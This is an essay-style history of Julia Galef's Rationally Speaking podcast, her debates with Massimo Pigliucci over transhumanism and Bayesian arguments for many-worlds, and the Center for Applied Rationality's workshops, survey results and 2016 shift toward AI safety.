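# Julia Galef, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Rationally Speaking podcast

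## The podcast, its hosts and the two movements behind it

Rationally Speaking was an American podcast about science, philosophy and how to reason well. It ran for 263 episodes, from early 2010 to December 2021. Julia Galef, a writer with a degree in statistics, and Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York, hosted it together for the first five years, and Galef then hosted it alone. The New York City Skeptics, a nonprofit that promotes critical thinking and science education, sponsored the show. During its run, Galef also became a leading figure in the rationalist community, a loose group of people, gathered mostly around blogs, who study how to think and decide better, so she could introduce rationalist ideas to listeners from the skeptic movement.

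### The show

In *Podcast Teaser*, Pigliucci (2009) announced the podcast on 2 December 2009 on his blog, also called Rationally Speaking. He promised an episode every two weeks. The hosts would post a short introduction to each topic beforehand and read the most interesting comments on air. The first topic was whether being rational is worth the trouble. Pigliucci's post set out the case against: human brains violate logic and invent reasons afterwards, irrationality may make people happier, and many people take "rational" to mean "cold", like the Vulcans of Star Trek. A reader who asked for a definition of rationality was told that the hosts had left it open on purpose. Another, months behind on the skeptic podcasts The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe and Skepticality, wondered how to fit the show in, a small sign that the first listeners already followed such podcasts.

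The first episode, "Why be rational?", came out on 1 February 2010, although Podm8's *Rationally Speaking Podcast* lists it under 21 January. Benny Pollak produced the show in his studio in Greenwich Village. In its first year it was largely a conversation between the two hosts. Of the first 23 episodes, which run to early December 2010, only eight have a guest's name in the title. Those guests included the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Eugenie Scott, who talked about creationism. Two other episodes were question-and-answer sessions.

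Pigliucci left in 2015 to focus on other projects, as Galef explains on the Rationally Speaking website, and she took over the recording and production. From then on, she usually interviewed one guest. Play Podcasts lists two episodes from the spring of 2016, each just under an hour long. In one, Uri Simonsohn explained how he detects fraud in social science, and in the other, Tom Griffiths argued that the brain might be more rational than the research on its errors suggests. The show had reached episode 131 by early April 2015, so the periods with and without Pigliucci have about the same number of episodes. In the last episode, on 23 December 2021, Galef asked the economist Michael Faye whether cash is the best way to help the poor.

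### Skeptics and rationalists

Scientific skepticism is a movement that tests claims, such as those about alternative medicine and the paranormal, against scientific evidence. It has little to do with philosophical skepticism, which doubts that anyone can know anything. Its best-known American organisation, the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, dates from 1976. The University of Chicago lists among the founding members the astronomer Carl Sagan, the novelist Isaac Asimov, the stage magician James Randi and the science writer Martin Gardner. These four are still the movement's heroes. A skeptic typically takes a claim already in circulation, asks what evidence supports it and whether anyone has tested it under controlled conditions, and presents the answer in a magazine, podcast or conference talk.

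Pigliucci grew up in Italy and was a professor of ecology and evolution at the University of Tennessee before he moved to philosophy. He told the History of Emotions Blog, in *Massimo Pigliucci on philosophy clubs and the Community of Reason*, that in 1997 he heard local politicians wanted creationism back in the schools. He campaigned for a "Darwin Day" instead, and a skeptic group then asked him to join.

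The rationalist community is younger and began online. Its name has nothing to do with the rationalism of Descartes. From 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial intelligence (AI), and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In February 2009, a year before the podcast started, Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new forum, LessWrong. His long series of essays there, known as the Sequences, draws on probability theory and on research by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman into cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgement. Rationalists want both to hold accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality) and to act in ways that achieve their goals (instrumental rationality). The community was interested in AI from the start. In 2000 Yudkowsky had helped to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute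 (MIRI), which originally aimed to speed up the development of AI. He later came to think that machines more intelligent than people might be dangerous, and the institute turned to managing that risk.

Skeptics and rationalists both trust science and distrust gut feeling, and most are irreligious. Rationalists think no better of astrology than skeptics do, but the two groups differ on whether it is worth discussing at length.

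Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, criticized the habit of refuting easy targets in *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argues that people who spend their time refuting beliefs that never tempted them come to think that false beliefs are easy to spot and belong to somebody else. The title refers to inoculation, in which a weak germ makes the body immune to a strong one. Alexander fears that arguing against weak opponents likewise makes people immune to real doubt about their own views. His example is the common claim that no study has ever found homeopathy effective. He points out that dozens have, including large double-blind trials. He agrees that homeopathy does not work, but says the people who make this claim have not checked. For him, rationality is about "Self-ing irrationality", or looking for errors in one's own thinking.

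Ken Arromdee, one of Alexander's readers, replied that "no evidence" in ordinary speech means no good evidence, so the debunkers were not being sloppy. Another commenter noted drily that Alexander was doing to skeptics what he accused them of doing to homeopaths. I would add only that Alexander gives no count of what skeptics write about.

John Horgan, a science journalist from outside the rationalist community, supports half of the contrast. In 2016 he told an audience at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism (NECSS), which the New York City Skeptics helped to run, that they did not apply their skepticism equally. In the extract in *Science journalist recommends going easy on Bigfoot* (2016), on Andrew Gelman's blog, he named God, ghosts, heaven, ESP, astrology, homeopathy and Bigfoot as "soft targets", along with disbelief in global warming, vaccines and genetically modified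 food. Horgan reported in *My Response to Responses to My Critique of "Skepticism"*, in Scientific American, that skeptics reacted with both hostility and gratitude.

The other half, that skeptics left their own reasoning alone, fits the podcast less well. The 2010 episodes in Podm8's list cover creationism, superstition and pseudoscience, but the hosts also devoted one episode to when to defer to experts and another, with Brendan Nyhan, to false beliefs that "refuse to die". In December their guest was Carol Tavris, co-author with Elliot Aronson of *Mistakes Were Made (But Not by Me)*, a book about self-justification. The reviewer for American Scientist explains that self-justification lets people feel better about a mistake without noticing what they are doing, so they go on to make more. The episode's title, "Everybody Making Mistakes, Except Us...", looks like a joke at the skeptics'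 expense.

Skeptics could also find this research without LessWrong. Tavris had already discussed it in April 2010 on another podcast, For Good Reason. According to the summary in the Center for Artistic Activism's *Carol Tavris* (2010), she explained how psychics live with themselves and why their customers stay gullible before turning to the skeptic movement. That order may be telling, but she did include the movement. Rationalists heard complaints on their own forum that they were not skeptical enough of themselves. The two movements still differed in emphasis, since self-deception was the main subject for rationalists but one of many topics for skeptics.

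The gap was wider on AI. Some skeptics classed thinking machines with alien visitors, since nobody had ever seen such a machine. People on LessWrong replied that missing evidence counts more heavily against a claim when we would expect to have that evidence if the claim were true. Careful trials should show an effect if homeopathy works, so their failure to show one is strong evidence against it. But even if machines could one day think, nobody should have expected a demonstration by 2010, so the lack of one was only weak evidence against the possibility.

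### Bayes' rule

That argument is an informal use of Bayes' rule, the piece of mathematics that rationalists refer to most. The rule gives the probability of a claim after some new evidence has come in. It depends on how probable the claim was beforehand (the prior), and on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, and with the bar read as "given":

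P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose that a listener gives a 10% probability to the claim that a new pill relieves headaches. A trial then comes out positive. Such a trial would come out positive 80% of the time if the pill works and 20% of the time if it does not. The calculation is:

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The listener should now believe the claim with a probability of about 31% (the posterior), though many people expect something nearer 80%. Out of 100 such pills, ten would work, and eight of those would get a positive trial. Of the 90 that do not work, 18 would also get a positive trial, so only eight of the 26 pills with positive trials would work.

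The evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (20%), so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9. A second, independent positive trial would raise them to 16:9, or a probability of 64%. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false doesn't change the odds, even if it sounds impressive.

The same arithmetic explains Alexander's homeopathy example. Someone who gives homeopathy a one in 10,000 chance of being true, because it would overturn a good deal of chemistry, should raise that only to about one in 2,500 after one positive trial of this quality. So there is evidence for homeopathy, but it is still very probably false. The rule does not supply the starting probability, so two people who start far apart can still disagree after seeing the same trial.

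### Galef in both movements

Galef received her statistics degree from Columbia in 2005, according to *Julia Galef*, her author page at Scientific American. She discovered organised skepticism through NECSS, according to the show notes of Skepticality (2013). The conference first took place in 2009, so she could only have been in the movement for a short time when Pigliucci announced her as his co-host that December. She rose quickly, moderating a panel on promoting skepticism at the April 2010 conference, according to the New England Skeptical Society (2010), and joining the board of the New York City Skeptics that August.

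Her link to LessWrong was public by April 2011, when a member of the forum announced Measure of Doubt, a blog she had started with her brother Jesse. The post, titled *New rationality blog*, recommended it for people without the patience for the Sequences or for long posts about Bayesian updating (changing one's beliefs in line with Bayes' rule). One reply is almost certainly Galef's, since its author answers a question about her explanation of why mirrors seem to reverse left and right. She writes that LessWrong has had "a significant influence on me", that she had drawn heavily on one of the Sequences for a talk about communication, and that more such talks were coming. She does not say who heard the talk, but she was also lecturing to skeptic and secular groups in these years, so the reply is early evidence of a way for the forum's ideas to reach those audiences.

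In 2012 Galef moved from New York to Berkeley to help found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Wallace (2021), in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, names her co-founders as the mathematician Anna Salamon, the research scientist Andrew Critch and the educator Michael Smith. The podcast was already two years old, so it cannot have begun as publicity for CFAR. Any rationalist ideas in its first two years must have come from elsewhere, most plausibly from Galef's own reading.

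Skeptics did not treat the move as a departure. Skepticality interviewed her in October 2013 as both president of CFAR and co-host of Rationally Speaking, and the interview covered her video about Bayes' rule. In 2015 the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry elected her a fellow, one of ten that year. The announcement, which Daniel Loxton's website reproduces in *Daniel Loxton Elected as a CSI Fellow*, identifies her as president and co-founder of CFAR, so the committee knew she also belonged to the other movement.

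Galef left CFAR in 2016 to concentrate on writing, and her book *The Scout Mindset* came out in 2021. By then outsiders saw her mainly as a rationalist. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in *Julia Galef*, a post on Noahpinion, that if the rationalist movement had a leader, it was her. Alexander wrote in *Book Review*, his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, that she had earned her fame through "long years of hard labor in the rationality mines". He recalled that most of the early rationalists had drifted away around 2012, some to AI and some to effective altruism, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good.

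## Galef and Pigliucci argue about transhumanism, Bayes and machine minds, 2010 to 2015

In September 2010, when the podcast was about seven months old, its two hosts began to argue on the air about ideas popular among rationalists. They continued on Pigliucci's blog, where Galef also posted and readers joined in.

### Does transhumanism need a movement?

Galef opened episode 17 of Rationally Speaking, *Transhumanism*, by saying that transhumanists want to use science and technology for "modifying our bodies and our minds to make us smarter, healthier, happier", and perhaps longer-lived. According to the show's description, the hosts asked first whether the movement's goals are realistic and then whether they are desirable.

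Pigliucci said that if transhumanism only means improving human life with technology, "that seems a pretty uncontroversial point", and nobody needs a movement for it. He thought the more ambitious goals, such as radical life extension and redesigned genomes, were unrealistic, but he did not think people could necessarily object to them in principle. His worries were practical, including unequal access and unforeseeable consequences.

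In October Galef replied on the blog with a post called *Human, know thy place!* She agreed with Pigliucci that better bodies, better minds and longer lives for everyone should be "a no-brainer", if they were feasible. But she argued that he had underestimated how many people think enhancement would be terrible even if it worked, rather than impossible or too dangerous. Many of them, she said, are respected professors and authors who make no appeal to religion.

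She sorted their case into three complaints. One is that enhancement is dehumanizing. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama held that people would lose an "essential" humanity, and respect for human dignity with it. Another is that a life without pain or death would have no meaning, as the environmental writer Bill McKibben feared. The last is that enhancement is hubris. The philosopher Michael Sandel wrote that mastery over nature would make people stop seeing life as a gift. Sandel had sat on President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, as had William Hurlbut, who called a preoccupation with anti-aging technology "spiritually immature and unmanly". The council's chairman, Leon Kass, made all three complaints.

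Galef argued that Fukuyama commits two fallacies. The first is essentialism, because he assumes a fixed human nature although people were once less knowledgeable, less healthy and more tribal than they are now. The second is the appeal to nature, because he assumes that whatever is natural is worth keeping. Her second point is stronger, because Fukuyama could reply to the first that schools and medicine changed how people live without changing their biology much, but he would still have to explain why that biology deserves protection. Skeptics knew the appeal to nature well because sellers of herbal remedies rely on it, so Galef was defending transhumanism with an objection her audience already used.

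Galef answered the other complaints mostly with ridicule. She traced the praise of suffering and humility to Christianity and asked secular writers who exactly they were afraid of offending. This origin may explain the attitude, but it doesn't show that McKibben is wrong about meaning.

Galef's post settles one point in reply to Pigliucci, that a claim is not uncontroversial if the chairman of a president's bioethics council rejects it. On whether the technology is realistic, she said only that people no longer necessarily lack hope of a remedy. She did not address inequality or unforeseen consequences, and she argued mostly with people who had never been on the show.

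Some readers noticed the gap. One agreed with everything Galef said about suffering but saw no use for a philosophical movement, since people will accept such technologies once they exist and become common. Another granted that opponents of progress exist but said they have never prevailed for long. He worried instead about genetics. Breeders have selected pigs for meat and chickens for eggs, he wrote, and everything they did not select for has suffered. Parents who choose intelligence or beauty for their children might make the same mistake. This is a good skeptical objection because it concerns what would actually happen, and Galef's post doesn't answer it.

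A third reader, Jim Fisher, asked what would be special about Mozart if everyone had his genius. Another commenter answered with a dialogue between two chimpanzees, one of whom fears that cleverer chimps would take the glory out of fetching a banana with a stick. The same commenter quoted fan fiction by a LessWrong member in which a character cannot understand why people don't want to be immortal. LessWrong readers were evidently already commenting on the blog, so Galef was not the only person bringing the forum's ideas there.

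### Science or Bayes?

Galef recommended reading to the blog's audience under the heading "Julia's picks". One of these picks led Pigliucci to three of Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics, and he published his reaction on 24 September 2010.

Yudkowsky's *The Dilemma* (2008), the essay that annoyed him most, uses a dispute in physics to make a point about scientific method. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which physicists use to calculate how likely each possible measurement result is, but a measurement yields only one result. On the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement "collapses" the wavefunction to that result. On the many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction never collapses, and every possible result occurs in its own branch of reality, though the observer sees only one branch. No experiment has yet decided between the two interpretations.

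Yudkowsky argues that, by the traditional ideal of science, a new theory has to make a new prediction and pass the test before it replaces the old one. Many-worlds came second and offers no such prediction, so physicists who decline to adopt it are "obeying the rules of Science." But he says many-worlds is simpler because it drops the extra rule about collapse. He means simpler in a strict sense, in that one could write both theories as computer programs and count the lines of code. Probability theory favours the simpler of two theories that predict the same things, whichever came first, so he concludes that the reader has to choose between science and Bayes.

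In the notation of Bayes' rule, with M for many-worlds, C for collapse and E for all the experiments so far, the comparison is:

P(M | E) / P(C | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | C)] × [P(M) / P(C)]

If both theories predict the same results, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds depend only on the priors. Yudkowsky takes the priors from Solomonoff induction, which ties a theory's prior probability to the length of the shortest program that expresses it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Each additional binary digit halves the probability. If the collapse rule added ten digits to the program, many-worlds would start with odds of 2^10 to 1, or about a thousand to one, and no experiment to date would have changed those odds.

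Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, began by admitting that the word "singularity" makes him wary. It refers to a predicted moment when machines start to improve themselves and surpass human intelligence, and he had already debated it with Yudkowsky on the video site BloggingHeadsTV. He had no objection to Bayes' rule, which he had used in his own research and compared to the skeptics' maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Many philosophers consider the rule a good model of how science works, so he was baffled by the title of Yudkowsky's essay, which implied that the two conflict.

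He wrote that the essays contain no argument and that two of them are fictional dialogues, one of which reminded him of Ayn Rand's novel Atlas Shrugged. He argued that Bayesian reasoning could not settle the dispute, because the data do not change the priors. He did not accept simplicity and beauty as evidence, because in the history of physics the simpler or more beautiful theory has often been wrong. The order in which theories appear may matter for a while, he wrote, but should not in the long run.

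The first complaint is too harsh. The remark about counting lines of code is an argument in outline, and a commenter called Furcas pointed out that the full version took about 30 posts. Pigliucci replied that he was not going to read 30 posts, and that one post should at least contain a sketch. He also took Yudkowsky to be recommending a non-empirical path as superior. *The Dilemma* is more careful than that. Yudkowsky explains that scientists adopted the rule of experiment because clever people in armchairs kept fooling themselves, and he doubts that a course in Solomonoff induction could replace it. His example is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoners and who also helped a project to test the Torah for hidden prophecies. (The project failed to confirm any.)

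The best exchange was about priors. A commenter called ianpollock wrote that theories with identical predictions are still not equally probable. Pigliucci answered that simplicity "should not alter the priors". ianpollock disagreed, borrowing an example from another reader. He argued that no test can distinguish the claim that humans evolved from the claim that humans evolved and God then gave them undetectable souls, yet the second must be less probable because it contains the first and adds something that might be false. Pigliucci called this a "good point" and said he had been thinking of posteriors. He then fell back on the narrower position that if Yudkowsky only means that the simpler theory deserves a head start, he does not need Bayes, and he still has to show that many-worlds is simpler.

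The formula shows why he had to concede this. Pigliucci was right that the experiments cannot change the odds, but the odds need not be even. A weaker form of his historical point still holds. A later commenter compared simple theories that turned out wrong to smokers who live to an old age. Such theories show that simplicity does not guarantee truth, but Yudkowsky had not said that it did.

Whether many-worlds is simpler was harder to settle. One reader argued that Copenhagen contains just as many worlds and then removes all but one. Another, tonyf, doubted that many-worlds was a finished theory. In the standard account, the probabilities of different results come with the collapse rule. If nobody can derive them without it, many-worlds does not make the same predictions, and its program is shorter because part of it is missing. A reader of *The Dilemma* in Yudkowsky's own online community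 raised the same problem. Another reader there noted that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language can shift the comparison by a fixed amount, which could easily exceed ten digits.

Others accepted the probability theory but denied that scientists ignore it. Tonyf gave the example of special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory, based on an invisible "ether", made the same predictions as Einstein's, but physicists soon preferred Einstein's because it was simpler. A reader of *The Dilemma* made a similar point about Copernicus, whose system at first fitted the data no better than Ptolemy's. I think this is the most damaging reply to Yudkowsky, because it accepts his mathematics but removes the dilemma. A commenter called miller recalled that Steven Novella, a physician and well-known skeptic, objected to the term "evidence-based medicine".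 Novella wanted doctors to take account of priors, and he thought the term put wildly implausible treatments such as homeopathy on the same level as other treatments.

Only weeks before, in episode 16 in August 2010, the hosts had discussed the related question of when an outsider may reject what the experts think. When a reader pressed Pigliucci on the physics, he deferred to the experts. If the superiority of many-worlds were so obvious, he wrote, "a few smart physicists would have figured it out by now". Yudkowsky claimed that the experts go wrong because their own rules forbid them to take simplicity into account. An outsider who can identify such a cause has a better reason to disagree than one who merely finds the experts' view odd. But the diagnosis has to be right, and the case of Einstein counts against Yudkowsky's.

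Deferring to physicists gave no clear answer on many-worlds. A quantum physicist named Justin thanked Pigliucci for the post and said that most of his colleagues just calculate and leave interpretation alone, while miller said that many physicists find many-worlds appealing. *The Dilemma* opens with a comment from an admirer of Yudkowsky who found many-worlds overwhelmingly likely after reading the series, but was "suspicious" of himself for believing the first explanation he could follow when so many brilliant physicists did not.

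Yudkowsky's concern about advanced AI came up in this discussion as a reason to distrust him. A commenter called Dan found much of Yudkowsky's writing on quantum mechanics sensible until some remark reminded him that Yudkowsky regarded super-intelligent, evil machines as one of the biggest threats to humanity. Dan then explained the many-worlds argument more fairly than Pigliucci had. Ianpollock objected to judging ideas this way, and told Pigliucci that studying the psychology of transhumanists cannot show whether a machine could improve itself. Yudkowsky's own readers were also unsure what physics had to do with AI. One of them, probably Shane Legg, wrote that he could not yet see the connection to the safety of human-level AI. Legg, whose question opens the essay, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

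The argument continued beyond the comment thread. When the blogger Chris Hallquist later accused Yudkowsky of a poor attitude to science, Scott Alexander defended Yudkowsky in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. Alexander thought much of the criticism was unfair and feared that people would come to dismiss anyone interested in rationality as an "anti-intellectual crackpot".

Bayes came up on the podcast mainly because listeners asked about it, first in episode 25 and again in episode 60, in May 2012, for which Podm8 lists "Bayesian vs. frequentist statistics" among the topics. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, so they don't assign one to a theory, which is simply true or false. Bayesians can, because they use probability to express degrees of belief. The argument about many-worlds requires the Bayesian definition.

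### Computers, minds and God

AI was not a regular subject in these years. Going by Podm8's descriptions, none of episodes 34 to 63, which ran from spring 2011 to June 2012, was devoted to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, first appeared as a bad example, in episode 34, on celebrities who mislead the public. The description lists Prince Charles on alternative medicine and Jenny McCarthy on vaccines as "easy targets", then raises the question of what to make of Kurzweil, who had written a book with a homeopath. Poor judgement about medicine is some evidence of poor judgement elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about computers, as ianpollock had complained the year before.

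A year later, in episode 59, the philosopher David Kyle Johnson joined the hosts before a live audience at NECSS, the skeptics' conference, to present the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published in 2003. If some civilizations become able to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, and run a great many, simulated people would far outnumber the original ones, and anybody with experiences like ours would probably be simulated. To avoid that conclusion, one has to hold that almost no civilization gets that far, or that almost none of those that do choose to run such simulations. One could also deny Bostrom's assumption that a simulated person would be conscious. The episode's estimate of the probability that we live in a simulation was roughly 20%.

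Johnson was mainly interested in the argument's implications for religion. He thought it might solve the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. If our world is a simulation, its programmer could be to blame. An idea that rationalists and transhumanists liked to discuss reached a hall full of skeptics as a new argument in the debate about God.

In October 2013, the hosts devoted episode 95 to Bostrom's assumption about consciousness. They and the philosopher Gerard O'Brien discussed whether the mind is a kind of computer and, in the words of Rationally Speaking's *The computational theory of mind* (2013), "the possibility of uploading people onto computers". On the computational theory, thinking is information processing, and the pattern of the processing is what matters. If the pattern is enough, a computer that reproduced the pattern of someone's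 brain would have that person's thoughts. If consciousness also depends on what brains are made of, the copy might behave like the person but feel nothing. Transhumanists who hope to survive as software need the pattern to be enough, and even then they have to explain why the copy would be the same person and not a twin.

The descriptions of these episodes do not mention any danger from advanced AI, although Yudkowsky's institute had been working on the subject for years. The description of the transhumanism episode includes a warning of "dire consequences", but from tampering with human nature. Galef's reply to Pigliucci does not mention AI. The danger may still have come up in passing on the air.

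Episode 113, in 2014, dealt with the Turing test and Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. At an event in London in June 2014, 33% of the judges took Goostman for a human, and the organizers announced that it had passed the test. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes, but he had not set that figure as a pass mark.

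The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried the program and reported in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* that it could not say how many legs a camel has. He asked whether people really had so low an opinion of 13-year-old boys. The program relied mostly on its persona, since judges forgave a foreign child for answers they would not have accepted from an adult.

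Eleven years later Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the test again with large language models. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, it scored 36%, close to Goostman's score. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

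## What CFAR taught about bias and decisions, and how it reached listeners

While Galef was still debating Pigliucci on the podcast, she was helping to turn LessWrong's advice on thinking into paid classes.

### From staff training to CFAR

CFAR grew out of training for new staff at MIRI. In Vice's *The ‘Rationality’ Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers* (2016), Salamon, who ran that training, said that it "required a lot of rationality training" in practice, and that she came to think the exercises were worth developing for their own sake. Critch, then finishing a doctorate in mathematics, attended her test workshop as a participant, and she made him an instructor halfway through. Smith answered an advertisement. Galef, who served as president until the end of 2016, heard about the project from mutual friends.

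Jennifer Kahn gave a more specific reason in The New York Times Magazine that January. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to do something about it. The two accounts are compatible, and the names of the first events support Kahn's. Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists the announcement of a week-long "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk" in May 2011. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) By the following spring, the organizers had dropped "Existential Risk" from the title.

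In a 2013 fundraising post, *Why CFAR?*, CFAR said it wanted to build a community of people with competence, epistemic rationality and a desire to do good. Its account of epistemic rationality stressed keeping beliefs accurate when data are scarce or one conclusion is tempting. Competence, which included following through on plans and pushing past fears, is close to what LessWrong calls instrumental rationality.

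### Three techniques

Melissa Beswick, a research coordinator, attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. According to Vice, she shared a crowded hostel for five days with about 36 other people, most of them young and working in technology. The fee was $3,900, though she had a scholarship. One of the first tasks was to write a "bugs list" of personal problems to work on. CFAR still has participants do this on the first evening so they can try each technique on something in their own lives.

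The class on trigger-action planning deals with habits. A participant chooses something she keeps failing to do, such as opening her post, and attaches one small action to a moment that already occurs every day: "When I put down my keys, I open the top letter." She then rehearses the sequence in her head until the first part brings the second to mind. A vague trigger, such as "in the evening", usually fails because nothing marks the moment. Psychologists call trigger-action plans implementation intentions and were studying them long before CFAR existed.

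In goal factoring, a method for making decisions, the participant lists everything she hopes to get from something she does or plans to do, then looks for a better way to get each item. CFAR applied the method to its own workshops in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). Someone who wants to attend to support the rationality movement could start a local meetup instead, someone who wants a break from daily life could go camping with friends, and someone who wants to get better at reaching goals could write weekly reviews of her progress. If the alternatives cover everything on a person's list, she can save the fee. If she still wants to go, she has probably left a goal off the list.

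CFAR teaches people who disagree to find their cruxes. A crux is a reason so important to a belief that the person would change her mind if the reason turned out to be false. Suppose Ana wants to buy a car and Ben does not. Ana complains about the buses, but on reflection she would still want a car if they ran on time, because her real reason is to visit her mother at weekends. She would give up the car if hiring one for those weekends were cheaper. Ben objects to the expense, and would agree to buy if hiring cost more. They now share a crux, which CFAR calls a "double crux", and can look up the prices instead of arguing about buses. Pigliucci and his commenter ianpollock had done something similar in 2010, when they narrowed their quarrel about priors to whether many-worlds really is the simpler theory.

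CFAR acknowledges that it borrowed much of the rest of the programme. Reference class forecasting, in which people predict how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, comes from Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Focusing, a way of putting a vague feeling into words, comes from Eugene Gendlin, and negative visualization comes from the Stoics. CFAR's contribution was mainly to select the techniques and have people practise them together.

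Learning alongside other people may matter most, which would make the same things hard to teach by podcast. Duncan Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, opened an hour-long session at an effective altruism conference by telling the audience it was "not going to work". An episode of Rationally Speaking also lasted about an hour, and its listeners had no partner or bugs list.

### What the surveys found

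CFAR has two kinds of evidence about its workshops. Press accounts have mostly described the one with less statistical power, a small randomized trial that began in 2012. According to Vice, CFAR accepted 50 people but let only 25 attend, then surveyed both groups and people close to them. Those who attended became less prone to anxiety and low moods (neuroticism) and more confident that they could achieve their goals (self-efficacy).

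In 2013, CFAR itself gave a less flattering account. It reported 15 applicants admitted at random and 17 controls, which does not match Vice's figures, and said that income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen after a year. CFAR had also asked so many questions that it expected some results to look significant by chance. It disclosed this on LessWrong, but by late 2015 it had still not published the trial in full, and Dan Keys, its research associate, told readers there that this had been a mistake.

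The other study was larger but had no control group. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) compared people's survey answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 answered the second. He reported the changes as effect sizes, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. An effect of 0.3 would move a participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

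The largest effect, 0.45, was on how people approached projects, for instance whether they planned for obstacles. Participants also found their emotions more helpful (0.41), were happier with their work (0.36) and felt less stuck (0.31). They reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. The gains in self-efficacy (0.16) and emotional stability (0.13) were small but consistent with the trial's results. Income, working hours and satisfaction with friendships did not change. Satisfaction with romantic life rose, apparently because the share of participants with partners rose from 58% to 67%.

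Of the 24 measures, 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the answers, at least, had changed. The main difficulty, as Keys himself pointed out, is that a participant who had only learned the right answer would respond the same way as one who had changed her habits. For example, the workshop teaches people to plan for obstacles, and the survey then asks whether they do. That item rose more than any other in its group. Randomization would not have solved this problem, because people know whether they attended.

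People who gained little may also have ignored the second survey. If no one who failed to reply had changed, the largest effect would fall from 0.45 to about 0.31. Or people may sign up when life is going badly and then recover anyway. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their average answer was 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, very slightly towards "high". This was a guess by the people running the workshops, and a control group would have been better.

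The study provides almost no evidence on whether the workshop reduced bias. Keys tested for overconfidence and two other well-known errors, but he could not detect them in his participants even before the workshop, so he could not test whether it reduced them. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

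CFAR's evidence is therefore far more about competence than accurate belief. Keys wrote that the study had not focused on participants' beliefs. Posting on LessWrong as Dan, he explained that there was no definitive measure of rationality, and that he used the standard psychological scales mainly as a "sanity check" on whether the workshop did anything.

Kahn's verdict was similarly mixed. She found some of the techniques useful for changing her own habits, but disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. Readers replied on LessWrong, in the thread *“The Happiness Code”—New York Times on CFAR*. The member who posted the link thought the article was mostly positive, apart from some eye-rolling at Yudkowsky and at people who take cryonics seriously. Another objected that Kahn's quotations from Yudkowsky dated from 2001 or earlier. These replies defended Yudkowsky but did not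 address her complaints about the workshop.

### AI safety, and a new start in 2025

On 3 December 2016, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would focus on improving the thinking of people who work on existential risk, especially risk from AI. She argued that the field lacked good collective reasoning more than it lacked supporters.

Several readers disliked the change. One had enjoyed a workshop that May, but had been willing to go partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose AI work this reader doubted. Another feared that participants would feel pressure to accept that AI safety mattered instead of thinking it through. This is the stronger objection, because an organisation that teaches reasoning but has already settled on an answer will struggle to notice when its methods favour that answer. CFAR replied that it would continue the public workshops,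 partly because it valued an independent rationality community and partly because it needed the money.

Galef stepped down at the end of that month. Little besides the timing suggests that she left in protest. She later said that her work at CFAR was not achieving as much as she wanted. A week after the announcement, Salamon wrote that Galef would start a small project under CFAR's auspices to help people in effective altruism, technology and universities talk through their disagreements. According to Rice's timeline, the project was to take no position on AI. In a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, Galef argued that better ways of predicting, disagreeing and deciding together could improve the world much as the scientific revolution did.

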